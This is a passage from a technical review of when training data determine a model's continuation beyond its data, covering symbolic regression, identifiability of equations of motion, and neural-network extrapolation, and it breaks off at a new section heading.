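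Zheng and colleagues call log(x + 1) and sin x the ground truth and describe the test as recovering the underlying function, but neither function generated any of the data. If the aim is to find the generating function, MOSAIC-SR succeeded at degrees 2 and 5 and failed at degrees 7 and 10. Calling the logarithm a recovery assumes that someone wanted the logarithm. That may be reasonable if the polynomial stands for a scientist's approximation, but the assumption comes from outside the data. At x = 2, log(x + 1) is 1.10 and the degree-10 polynomial is −64.8, so the correct prediction there depends on which function the test is meant to recover.

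The preference for short formulas probably doesn't explain the sine result. A frequency of 0.9992 leaves a misfit that is very likely far above the threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, so if the search had found T₉, the selection rule would have returned it for its perfect fit. More likely, the search never found T₉. A network trained on equations full of sines and logarithms readily generates formulas containing them, while T₉ requires five coefficients to be right at once.

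Other programs extrapolated differently from the same data. Given the degree-5 polynomial for the sine, PySR returned a sine with a complicated argument, whereas MOSAIC-SR had returned the polynomial. Given the degree-10 polynomial for the logarithm, Operon returned very nearly log(x + 1), but wrote the 1 as exp(sin(cos 1.5708)), which equals 1 to within a few millionths. By node count, this formula is much longer than log(x + 1), although the two give almost identical predictions wherever both are defined.

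## When a trajectory does not fix the equation of motion

An equation of motion gives a system's rate of change at every possible state, but a recording covers only the states the system visited, which are the training window. These states often form a curve in a space of two or more dimensions, and a wrong equation can match the true one along the whole curve, sometimes exactly.

### A small swing of a pendulum

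Let θ be the angle of a frictionless pendulum from its lowest position, θ′ its angular velocity and θ″ its angular acceleration. In suitable units of time, the true law is θ″ = −sin θ. Keeping two terms of the sine's Taylor series gives a rival:

θ″ = −θ + θ³/6.

If the pendulum starts at rest at 0.5 radian (about 29 degrees), the two accelerations never differ by more than 0.0003 during the swing. The rival runs slow by about 0.016%, so after ten full swings the predicted angles are within about 0.005 radian of each other. A longer recording would reveal the drift, but only to a modeller who knows the pendulum's length very precisely, because an error of a third of a millimetre in a one-metre pendulum is enough to hide it.

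| Angle (radians) | True acceleration | Rival's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4794 | −0.4792 |
| 1 | −0.841 | −0.833 |
| 2 | −0.909 | −0.667 |
| √6 ≈ 2.449 | −0.638 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.598 | +0.104 |
| π ≈ 3.142 | 0 | +2.03 |

The real pendulum can balance upright, at π radians. The rival has a false balance point at √6 radians, beyond which it accelerates away from the bottom. When released from rest at 2.5 radians, the real pendulum falls back, while the rival's angle grows without limit. When pushed to a speed of 1.8 at the bottom, the real pendulum rises to 2.24 radians and returns, but the rival passes √6 and never comes back.

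If the modeller knows that acceleration depends only on the angle, and does so analytically, exact data from the small swing exclude this rival. If acceleration might also depend on velocity, even exact data are not enough. The energy E = θ′²/2 − cos θ stays at −cos 0.5, or about −0.878, throughout the swing. The equation

θ″ = −sin θ − (E + 0.878)·θ′

therefore has the same solution (apart from rounding), because the extra term is zero at every state the pendulum visits. But after a release from 1 radian, this second pendulum would lose energy until it swung to only 0.5 radian, whereas the real one would keep swinging to 1.

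### Two oscillators on one circle

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, give a simpler example of exact agreement. Their two systems are

x′ = y, y′ = −x

and

x′ = y(x² + y²), y′ = −x(x² + y²).

The trajectory x = cos t, y = −sin t starts at (1, 0) and goes round the unit circle. It satisfies the first system because x′ = −sin t = y and y′ = −cos t = −x. It also satisfies the second system, because x² + y² = 1 on the circle, which makes the extra factor equal to 1.

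On a circle of radius 2 the factor is 4, so the second system completes a circle in π/2 units of time, while the first still takes 2π. Both systems move in circles at every radius, so a drawing of their orbits would look the same. Telling them apart requires timing the motion on another circle.

*The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) mentions the case of a body on a circular orbit. Gravity and a linear spring can exert the same pull at the orbit's radius. At twice that radius, gravity is a quarter as strong and the spring's pull is twice as strong.

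### How much a trajectory has to cover

If two equations fit the same trajectory, their difference is zero at every state on it. Adding any nonzero function that is zero at all those states to the true equation gives another equation that fits the trajectory. So if a class of functions contains the sums and differences of its members, the equation is unique within that class exactly when the only member that is zero on the whole trajectory is the zero function. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Well-Definedness of Physical Law Learning* and work out what it requires for several classes. In the table, the "inputs" are the quantities the equation may use, such as x and y, or the height and slope of a wave.

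| Class of equation | When exact data determine the equation |
|---|---|
| Linear | No input is a linear combination of the others |
| Polynomial | No polynomial in the inputs, except zero, vanishes on all the data |
| Analytic | No analytic function of the inputs, except zero, vanishes on all the data |
| Continuous, or infinitely differentiable | The inputs come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values |

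On the unit circle, neither x nor y is a constant multiple of the other, so the first oscillator is the only linear system that fits. But x² + y² − 1 is zero everywhere on the circle, so a modeller who allows quadratic terms can add a constant multiple of it to either equation and fit the trajectory equally well.

Scholl and colleagues borrow another example from earlier work on learning equations for waves. The Korteweg–De Vries equation describes waves in shallow water, and one of its solutions is a single hump that travels at speed c without changing shape. That hump also satisfies the simpler equation u_t = −c·u_x, under which everything moves at speed c. The two equations predict different speeds for a hump of another size. For example, a hump twice as tall travels at 2c under the Korteweg–De Vries equation but still at c under the simpler one.

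Shumaylov and colleagues ask which systems produce trajectories that cover enough. Their definition of *chaos* has two parts. Nearby states must eventually separate, and some trajectory must come arbitrarily close to every state in the set. They prove two positive results:

- If a system is chaotic over its whole domain, a single trajectory can determine its equation among all continuous functions, because continuous functions that agree arbitrarily close to every point agree everywhere.
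- If a system with d variables is chaotic only on an *attractor*, a set of states towards which nearby trajectories converge, a single trajectory can determine its equation among analytic functions. A sufficient condition is that the attractor's *Hausdorff dimension* exceeds d − 1.

Hausdorff dimension extends dimension to irregular sets and need not be a whole number. The condition works because the points where a nonzero analytic function vanishes have dimension at most d − 1, like a surface in ordinary space. The Lorenz system has three variables, and numerical estimates put the dimension of its attractor at about 2.06. Earlier proofs establish that the dimension is above 2, so the theorem applies.

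The paper's subtitle, "Discovery requires chaos", is a stronger claim than these theorems support. For continuous functions, the proof uses only the coverage, not the separation of nearby states. For example, two clock hands that turn steadily at speeds 1 and √2 eventually come close to every pair of positions, which is enough to determine the equation. But trajectories that start close together always stay the same distance apart, so there is no chaos.

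A single trajectory can determine an analytic equation of motion even when the system is not chaotic. Shumaylov and colleagues give the example of a damped oscillator that spirals into its resting point. Every straight line through that point crosses the spiral infinitely often, at points that crowd towards the centre. If two analytic equations both fit the spiral, their difference is zero at all those crossings, so it must be zero along every such line, and the equations are identical. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) nevertheless cites the theory as establishing that chaos is necessary for unique discovery from one trajectory. It concludes that the true model of a non-chaotic system may be unidentifiable and sets out to learn useful models instead. The systems it studies settle to a steady state, as the damped oscillator does.

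### Conserved quantities and known laws

A *conserved quantity* is a function of the state, such as energy, that stays constant during the motion. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that if a system has a non-constant analytic conserved quantity, no trajectory can determine the system's equation among analytic functions. The proof generalises the pendulum example. The conserved quantity minus its value on the trajectory is an analytic function that is zero along the trajectory, so a modeller can add any multiple of it to the equation without changing that trajectory.

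Observing more releases of the pendulum does not fix its equation of motion if the number of releases is finite. For releases from 0.5, 1 and 2 radians, with energies E₁, E₂ and E₃, the product (E − E₁)(E − E₂)(E − E₃) is zero throughout all three swings, where E is the pendulum's energy. Adding any multiple of this product to the equation of motion therefore leaves the three swings unchanged.

The theorem also applies to the frictionless double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which Shumaylov and colleagues present in their introduction as a chaotic system that is easier to discover. They later acknowledge that such a system is not chaotic in the full space of positions and momenta, because each trajectory stays at one energy. An analytic equation that differs from the true one at other energies can fit the trajectory equally well, however chaotic the motion is at that energy.

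Knowing a law in advance can restore uniqueness. Both systems in the circular oscillator example conserve x² + y², so knowing that conservation law isn't enough to tell them apart. Shumaylov and colleagues add the condition that the velocity is at right angles to the line from the centre and the speed equals the distance from the centre. The second system violates this condition everywhere except on the unit circle and at the centre. Away from the centre, the condition allows only two velocities at each point, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, and the observed trajectory determines which is correct.

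This law is so strong that it leaves little to discover. Shumaylov and colleagues concede that their first theorem about known laws helps only when the law already leaves a finite number of candidates. Their second theorem allows a weaker law but restricts the equation's form. For the oscillator, equations of that form can describe only steady rotation about a centre and uniform drift, and three constants specify them completely. In both cases, prior knowledge provides nearly all of the equation.

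### Chaotic benchmarks

Shumaylov and colleagues argue that benchmarks full of chaotic systems make discovery methods look more reliable than they are. A method can do well in testing because the test trajectories happen to determine the equation, and then fail on the stable systems that engineers build.

Gallo and colleagues compared chaotic and non-chaotic regimes within one system, the Lorenz-84 model of the atmosphere, because when different systems are compared, the chaotic one may also have a simpler equation. They changed only the forcing, which produced one steady regime, two periodic ones and five chaotic ones. They ran SINDy and PySR on each regime and scored the resulting equations from 0 to 1 for having the right terms and coefficients.

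| Regime | SINDy | PySR |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 |
| Small cycle | about 0.64 | about 0.89 |
| Large cycle | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Chaotic (five regimes) | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |

These scores are for plentiful noise-free data, with about 2,100 readings or more for the last two rows. Scores were as high for the large cycle as for chaos, so success depended on whether the visited states separated the candidate terms. When Gallo and colleagues supplied only the correct terms, both programs also recovered the equation perfectly from the small cycle. Even with that help, SINDy scored 0 and PySR 0.49 on data from the system at rest.

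The complaint about benchmarks is partly right, because tests on systems that visit many states do make a method look better than it is. But a system need not be chaotic for its trajectory to determine the equation of motion, and it needs to visit fewer states if the list of candidate terms is short.

In the same study, Gallo and colleagues removed every correct term from SINDy's library, and SINDy still predicted held-out data almost perfectly on two of the five small-cycle trajectories.

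### Sparse linear systems

In a linear system, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables, and the weights form a matrix A. It is an established theorem that one exact trajectory determines almost every such matrix. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2026) point out in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* that "almost every" refers to matrices with no built-in tendency to contain zeros. Models of genes or social networks are usually sparse, meaning that most of their weights are zero, so the theorem may not cover them.

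Suppose x₁′ = x₂′ = 0, so x₁ and x₂ never change, and x₃′ = x₁ + x₂. In a run with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, x₃ rises at a rate of 3, so x₃′ = 3x₁ fits equally well. Any single run is ambiguous in this way, but a second run with a different ratio of x₁ to x₂ would rule out x₃′ = 3x₁.

Casolo and colleagues study random matrices in which each weight is zero with probability p. For n variables, the probability that no single trajectory can determine the matrix is at least

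1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − n·pⁿ·(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the chance that at least two rows contain only zeros. With ten variables and p = 0.9, this is 91%. With p = 0.5 it is about 0.004%. In large systems, the change from almost always identifiable to almost never happens around p = 1 − ln(n)/n. For a network of 1,222 genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, that threshold is about 0.994, and the network's actual proportion of zeros is about 0.999.

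They also fitted SINDy and neural networks to simulated trajectories and kept only the models that reproduced the data well. These models generally made more errors about which weights were zero when the true system was sparser. SINDy was partly an exception for small, very sparse systems, probably because its threshold sets many weights to zero anyway.

A new experiment can expose such errors. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) considers linear systems that an experimenter can drive with an input. It gives an example of two such systems that respond identically in one experiment but differently in another, and a formula for all systems consistent with a given experiment.

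### Exact data and noisy data

Even when exact data determine an equation uniquely, small errors in the data can lead to large errors in the equation. For example, solutions of an analytic equation are analytic in time, so one second of a suitable Lorenz trajectory, known exactly, would determine the rest of the trajectory and therefore which analytic equation produced it. In practice, measurement errors would make such a short recording almost useless for identifying the equation.

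The damped spiral has a similar weakness. Its uniqueness proof relies on crossings ever closer to the centre, but if the spiral shrinks by about 10% per unit of time, ten turns reduce it to 0.2% of its original size, and noise soon hides the later crossings.

Gallo and colleagues find that the number of readings needed to separate two equations grows as σ²/D, as it does in the testing bound. Here σ² is the variance of the error in the estimated rates of change, and D is the mean squared gap between the equations on the visited states. For the pendulum and its cubic rival, the root-mean-square gap during the small swing is about 0.00013. If each acceleration reading has an independent error of 0.01, a 95% ceiling requires about 65,000 readings.

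Noise can also make an ambiguous equation look unique. Checks for uniqueness test whether some combination of the inputs is zero throughout the data, and errors keep it from being exactly zero. Scholl and colleagues had this problem even without measurement noise. They used a function that equals its own slope, but errors from estimating the slope numerically made the two look independent, so their simplest check wrongly reported a unique equation.

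In *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) derive thresholds that allow for noise. Their check for linear equations recognised unique cases until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but ambiguous ones only up to about 10⁻⁵. For polynomial and other analytic equations, the limits were about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. When the noise is too large for either verdict, the check returns no decision. These results concern whether a modeller can tell that an equation is unique. Shumaylov and colleagues describe the stability of the recovered equation itself as the most significant open problem.

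### From one basin of attraction to another

Some systems have more than one attractor, a long-term behaviour that the system can settle into. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it, and a trajectory never leaves its basin. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (ICML 2024), Göring, Hess and colleagues asked whether a model trained in one basin can predict what happens in another. They note that most benchmarks do not test this because their systems have only one attractor.

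Their main example is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained three kinds of model on four trajectories that all ended in the same valley: neural networks that learn the rates of change, recurrent networks, and *reservoir computers*, in which a fixed random network processes the data and training adjusts only the output weights. They trained each kind 50 times and tested the models from a grid of starting states that included some leading to each valley. The models matched the training trajectories but generally failed to reproduce the second valley, and adding more trajectories that ended in the first valley did not help.

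SINDy succeeded when its library contained the necessary cubic term and failed without it. Göring and colleagues prove that with the right library, one trajectory is enough to fix the equation of motion unless the trajectory satisfies an algebraic equation, as the unit circle does. They also prove that a model class able to represent any smooth system contains infinitely many models that fit the training basin perfectly and are wrong elsewhere.

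That theorem doesn't establish which of these models training will find, so they also started from 20 networks that already predicted both basins well. Further training on one basin alone moved the networks away from this correct solution, raising error in the other basin about twentyfold while hardly changing error in the training basin.

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained a different result with reservoir computers. Their Duffing oscillator has resting points at x = ±3.16, and they trained the model on ten trajectories that all ended at the negative one. When the trajectories' starting positions and velocities ranged from −10 to 10, the model reproduced the positive resting point and correctly predicted where most starts in both basins would end. When the range was only −4 to 4, it did not reproduce the positive resting point and produced a false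 one near 1.11.

The wide range probably helped because fast trajectories pass through both valleys before friction traps them in one. The training data can then surround the unseen resting point, so predicting it is closer to interpolation. Accuracy also fell for test trajectories that started far outside the training range, even when the training data came from both basins.

In a harder test, a pendulum swung above three magnets and could come to rest over any of them. After training on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet, the reservoir computer predicted the right magnet for 67% of starts, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest one. Norton and colleagues suggest that its training method favours simple solutions. This inductive bias suits these systems, but we cannot tell from the training data whether it would suit another.

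A system can also leave its training window when an outside condition changes, such as the forcing in a climate model. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, call prediction in such new regimes "essentially unresolved". They attribute part of the difficulty to models that let a change in conditions alter every interaction between the variables, since in most physical equations it alters only a few. They penalised the extra dependencies and let the resting points move independently of the behaviour around them, and their models then predicted accurately past some tipping points without any data from beyond them.

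## Neural networks trained on known functions

A neural network's building blocks affect its predictions outside the training range, even though training does not involve choosing among formulas. In the simplest kind of network, the *multilayer perceptron*, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps that reduce the error on the data. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

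### How the activation function shapes the continuation

With a single input x, the graph of a first-layer ReLU unit is two straight pieces that meet at a kink. Later layers add more kinks, but only finitely many, and beyond the last one the network's output is a straight line. With several inputs, the same is true along every ray from the origin. In a tanh network, the first-layer units all approach −1 or 1 as x grows, so the later layers receive nearly constant inputs and the output levels off. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved both results for networks of any depth. Neither kind of network can therefore follow a sine indefinitely.

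These theorems describe what happens far enough from the training data, but don't specify how far that is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become close to linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions there always explained more than 99% of the variation. For very wide two-layer networks, they also proved that the slope approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

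*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that the output of a tanh network approaches its final level exponentially fast, but the speed depends on the weights. A unit that computes tanh(0.1x) has only reached 0.76 at x = 10, so a tanh network can keep curving for some distance past its data.

A network can extrapolate well when the way it continues beyond its training range suits the target function. Xu and colleagues show that ReLU networks can learn a linear function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. If one input never varies in training, or is always negative, the predictions can be wrong even for a linear target. Tanh networks extrapolated well when the target was also a tanh and the training range was wide enough. Networks that square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic well with two layers but not with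 four, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes.

Ziyin and colleagues proposed Snake, an activation function for periodic data defined as x + sin²x. A Snake network trained on a sine continued it at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude. However, *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that training often pushes a Snake network's frequency as high as possible and misses the correct one, even when the frequency is trainable. Periodic activations can still help on suitable tasks. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025), sine networks matched the accuracy of ReLU networks with far fewer units on addition that wraps around, as on a clock.

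Dakhmouche and Gorji added together several small networks of different depths. This cut the mean squared error on a sine outside the training range from 1.17 to 0.08. Always predicting zero would give about 0.5 over a full cycle. On a tanh target, the error rose from 0.002 to 0.008. The small networks used the sigmoid, another S-shaped activation, so by the paper's theorem the combined network must also level off. The improvement on the sine can therefore last only for a limited distance beyond the training range.

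### The sine and T₉ again

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 256 tanh units on the same noise-free readings they used for SINDy. They trained one copy on x and another on (sin x, cos x). They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN predicts missing values in a table from the complete rows, and TimesFM forecasts the next values of a series from the earlier ones.

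As before, errors are percentages of the average size of the correct values, and "outside" means [π, 3π]. Aguilar and colleagues scored each set of outside predictions twice, once against the sine and once against T₉.

| Source of data | Model | Input | Error inside | Error outside, against the sine | Error outside, against T₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Tanh network | (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
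| Sine | Tanh network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Sine | TabPFN | (sin x, cos x) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Sine | TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| Sine | TimesFM | earlier values and (sin x, cos x) | – | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| Sine | TimesFM | earlier values | – | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| T₉ | Tanh network | x | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| T₉ | TabPFN | x | – | 224.0% | 101.0% |
| T₉ | TimesFM | earlier values | – | 9.5% | 99.8% |

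The two copies of the network had the same error inside the window, but outside it their errors differed by a factor of about 520. The feature map causes this difference by placing every input on a circle. An input of 2.5π has the same sine and cosine as 0.5π, so the copy with the feature map receives identical numbers for both and must give the same answer. Every input between π and 3π falls on the same point of the circle as one between −π and π, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle, and that copy's error outside the window matches its error inside.

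### Reading the two scores together

The last column of the table, which gives error relative to T₉, is easy to misread. T₉ averages about 106 on [π, 3π], so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%, and any model whose predictions stay between −1 and 1 must be within one percentage point of that. A perfect sine has an error of 99.8%. The network trained on x has almost the same error, 100.6%, although it follows neither sine nor T₉.

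A score near 100% against T₉ therefore shows only that the predictions stayed small. A model that followed T₉ would score close to zero in that column. The polynomial that SINDy fitted to the sine scored 42.5% and was at least growing in the same direction as T₉. Scoring against the sine alone has a different weakness, because a large error does not show whether the model followed T₉ or did something else.

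Together, the scores roughly indicate what the failed models predicted. A constant prediction of −1 would score about 157% against the sine and 100.7% against T₉. The network trained on x came close to both figures, so its predictions probably fell after π, as the sine does, and levelled off near −1. TabPFN's scores imply that its predictions averaged around −1.3 or −1.4, slightly below any value in its training data.

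Networks trained on T₉ scored nearly the same in both columns as networks trained on the sine, although the noise-free readings were enough to tell the two functions apart.

### What the pretrained models brought with them

TimesFM continued the sine with an error of 8.9%, without a periodic map. When its earlier values came from T₉ instead, it still continued them as a sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against T₉. Its good result on the sine therefore partly reflects a bias toward repeating patterns, presumably acquired in pretraining. That bias suits many real series, such as daily temperatures, but it produced the wrong continuation for T₉.

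A model can also forecast well by copying. *Context parroting* (2025) describes a simple method that searches the earlier values for the stretch most like the latest one and repeats what followed it. On chaotic systems, this method beat the leading pretrained forecasters. Copying probably doesn't explain TimesFM's sine forecast, because the earlier values covered only one full wave and so contained hardly any repetition. But on a longer series, an accurate continuation would not show that a forecaster had found the rule that generated the values.

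TabPFN probably fails on x because of how it was pretrained. *From Tables to Time* (2025) explains that version 2 learned from synthetic tables whose rows were randomly split into known and unknown ones. The values to predict therefore usually lay within the range of the known values, so the model had little training in predicting beyond that range. The paper calls this limitation structural.

A later version of TabPFN seems less restricted. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 on 100 families of problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. It measured the model's predictions using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. On problems beyond the training range, the median R² was 0.76, compared with −1.67 for always predicting the largest training value. However, only 7.8% of the answers were correct,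 and in 70 of the 100 families none were. TabPFN v2.5 could often follow the trend beyond its data without finding the exact rule.

### A power law and an exponential

Aguilar and colleagues' second pair of functions is x² and 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and between those points they differ by at most about 0.25. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. The training data were 150 readings between x = 1 and x = 2 with noise of 0.2, and the test range ran from x = 2 to x = 10.

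Logarithms turn each function into a straight line, but on different axes. Log y rises in proportion to log x for x² and in proportion to x for the exponential. Aguilar and colleagues used least squares to fit a straight line on both kinds of axes to data from both functions.

| Source of data | Axes | Error inside | Error outside, against x² | Error outside, against 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
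| x² | log x, log y | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | x, log y | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x−1) | log x, log y | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | x, log y | 1.1% | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The choice of axes almost completely determined the prediction outside the training range. On the exponential's axes, a line fitted to readings of x² predicted the exponential nearly as well as a line fitted to the exponential's own readings. Even with the right axes, the exponential is hard to predict accurately, because a growth rate 1% too high makes the prediction at x = 10 about 13% too high.

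Unlike the sine and T₉, these two functions are easy to tell apart from data inside the window. The ratio t from the testing bound is about 11, which puts no practical limit on a good test. The inside errors in the table also distinguish the right axes from the wrong ones, which have about three times the error. A modeller who compared the two lines would normally choose correctly. The experiment shows how strongly a map can affect the prediction, but not that the readings were insufficient to choose between the maps.

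With the right axes for x², the tanh network still had an error of 83.3% outside the training range, barely better than its 85.1% without any map. The logarithm narrows the test range but doesn't map it into the training range. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test, so the network still has to extrapolate, and its output levels off instead of continuing in a straight line. On the same axes, TabPFN had an error of 85.4% and TimesFM 28.3%.

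Aguilar and colleagues say TabPFN failed because its predictions stayed within the range of the training values. That is roughly right, but a constant prediction of 4 would score about 90%. TabPFN's predictions must have averaged about 6, a little above the training range and far below the true average of 41.

A linear model was wrong for another target, sin x · cos 2x, which equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2. Given sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x as inputs, least squares had an error of about 82% outside the window, because no weighted sum of those inputs contains sin 3x. A neural network can at least approximately multiply its inputs, and its error was 2.5%. These inputs repeat every 2π, so the network only had to interpolate.

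### A slightly wrong map, and too few examples

Aguilar and colleagues also used targets that depend on several angles at once. The benchmark's name refers to the *torus*, the space of all combinations of the angles. The main target is a weighted sum of the average and the product of the angles' sines. To test a network outside its training range, they added 2π to every angle, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The exact map replaces each angle x with (sin x, cos x).

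One test with two angles used a map whose frequency was 10% too low, (sin 0.9x, cos 0.9x). Errors are root-mean-square values, and always predicting the average would give an error of 0.369.

| Map | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| Frequency 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| Exact | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Frequency 1.02 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| Frequency 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
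| None | 0.012 | 0.554 |

The map with a frequency of 0.90 had about half the exact map's error inside the window and more than 30 times the exact map's error outside it. The advantage inside is too small to mean much, since three runs with the exact map varied by more than that. But a modeller could not have told from the error inside the window that the map was wrong.

The error outside the training range is large because predictions under this map repeat every 2π/0.9, or 6.98, instead of every 6.28. A test angle therefore gets the answer for an angle about 0.70 radian earlier. The calculated error from this shift is about 0.27, close to the measured 0.258.

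A frequency that is 10% too high is easier to detect than one that is 10% too low. With a frequency of 1.10, as the true angle runs from 0 to 2π, the mapped angle goes around the whole circle and then covers the first tenth of it again. Angles near the start and end of the window then share coordinates although their correct answers differ. The network can't fit both, so its error inside the window rises to 0.071. With a frequency of 0.90, the mapped angle covers only nine-tenths of the circle, so no two training angles share coordinates.

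With four angles, mapping only some of them correctly was worse than mapping none. The error outside the window was 0.35 with no map, between 0.50 and 0.60 with one to three angles mapped, and 0.009 with all four. Aguilar and colleagues conclude that a partly correct map can do harm. However, always predicting the average would have given an error of 0.25, so only the network with the full map was useful outside the window.

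Even the exact map needs enough examples. Aguilar and colleagues varied the training set size for a harder target, the product of all the sines, and scored the results by R².

| Angles | Training examples | R² inside | R² outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 729 | −0.80 | −0.79 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

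Good results took about 5ⁿ examples for n angles, which is 625 for four angles and 15,625 for six. At that rate, twelve angles would need about 244 million. Simpler targets need far fewer. With four angles and 256 examples, R² was 0.99 for a target built from products of three sines, compared with 0.67 for the product of all four.

Aguilar and colleagues say the score outside the training range collapses even when the score inside it is close to 1. In their results, however, the two scores fall together, as they should if the map has turned extrapolation into interpolation. A shortage of data is therefore less dangerous than a wrong map, because ordinary held-out data from the training range would reveal the shortage.

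### Sequences with a hidden period

In the sine experiment, one of the two inputs from the map is the answer itself, so the network only has to copy it. Another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues supplies the period but not the answers. They made a random list of P labels, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and repeated it over and over. A network had to give the correct label at every position in a sequence. The symbols in the sequence were random, so the position was the only clue.

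They used three architectures: the Transformer, which is the design behind most large language models, and Mamba and S4D, which read a sequence while updating an internal state. All three received each symbol's position through a *positional encoding*, numbers added to the symbol's representation. The training sequences contained four repetitions of the list, and the test sequences added two more.

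An encoding with the correct period, (sin 2πt/P, cos 2πt/P) for position t, gave an average error of at most 0.2% at the new positions for every architecture and every period from 64 to 512. The standard encoding for Transformers, which combines sines of many fixed frequencies, gave perfect labels inside the training range but errors of 98% to 99% beyond it, where random guessing would give 99.6%. The periods of those sines don't match P, so each new position has a combination of values that never occurred in training.

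Giving the network adjustable frequencies did not reliably solve the problem. With four adjustable frequencies and a period of 64, the Transformer had no error inside the training range and an average error of 66.7% outside it, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points over three runs. One perfect run and two complete failures would produce those figures. The network seems to have learned the period by luck in one run and memorised the positions in the other two. These runs were indistinguishable by their error inside the training range.

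In a side experiment, one S4D network was an exception to the general pattern. It had a small internal state and no positional encoding, and for a period of 512 its error was 0.0% both inside and outside the training range. With larger internal states, the error outside the range was 81.5% and 98.9%. Aguilar and colleagues don't discuss this case. S4D's internal state can oscillate, so the small version may have learned the period from the labels.

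### Who supplied the answer?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the experimenters knew the target was a sine with period 2π and gave the network functions with that period. Success therefore shows that the network can use a correct hint, but not that it discovered anything about the data.

Aguilar and colleagues largely accept this description, which is close to their thesis that information about the continuation has to come from outside the training data. They say that the need for some inductive bias is a classical point and that the mathematics of their maps is textbook material. Their experiment changes only the map, keeping the network and the readings fixed, to show how much the map affects the result. They recommend collecting a few readings from just beyond the window to choose between maps.

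The sine experiment demonstrates where the information came from, but it is weak evidence about what networks can learn. The sequence experiment is more informative about that because the network had to learn up to 512 arbitrary labels on its own.

The general thesis is also hard to refute, because Aguilar and colleagues count the architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and input format as possible sources of the missing information. If a network extrapolates well without a special map, they can attribute its success to one of these, as they do with TimesFM. Their more specific claims are easier to test. For example, they predict that a map with the wrong frequency will fail outside the window even though it scores no worse inside it.

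A less specific hint is sometimes enough. Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, rescaled the input to between 0 and 1 and gave its binary digits to an ordinary network. For example, 0.625 equals 1/2 + 1/8, so it becomes 1, 0, 1, followed by zeros. They trained the network on inputs below 0.7 and tested it on the rest. The targets were sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves, and the network received neither the shape nor the period.

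With 24 cycles between 0 and 1, the network with binary digits as inputs continued all four waves through the roughly seven cycles it was not trained on. So did a network with a standard set of sines and cosines as inputs. With 22.6 cycles, the sine-and-cosine network failed on every wave, while the binary-digit network still worked, though less reliably on the triangle wave. With 17 cycles, both networks gave poor results that varied widely from run to run.

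This weakens the claim that someone has to supply the right period, but the network still receives a set of periodic functions, because each binary digit switches regularly between 0 and 1 as the input grows, though these functions aren't chosen to match the target. The training data must reach past 0.5, since otherwise the first digit is never 1, and the method can't make predictions for inputs beyond 1. Powell and colleagues tested one architecture on exactly periodic signals and do not propose an explanation for why the method works.

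## What an extrapolation test can rule out, and where to place it

An extrapolation test can distinguish only between hypotheses that predict different results at the inputs tested. Its conclusions therefore depend on which rival hypotheses the modeller considers and where the test readings are taken.

### What a failure implies

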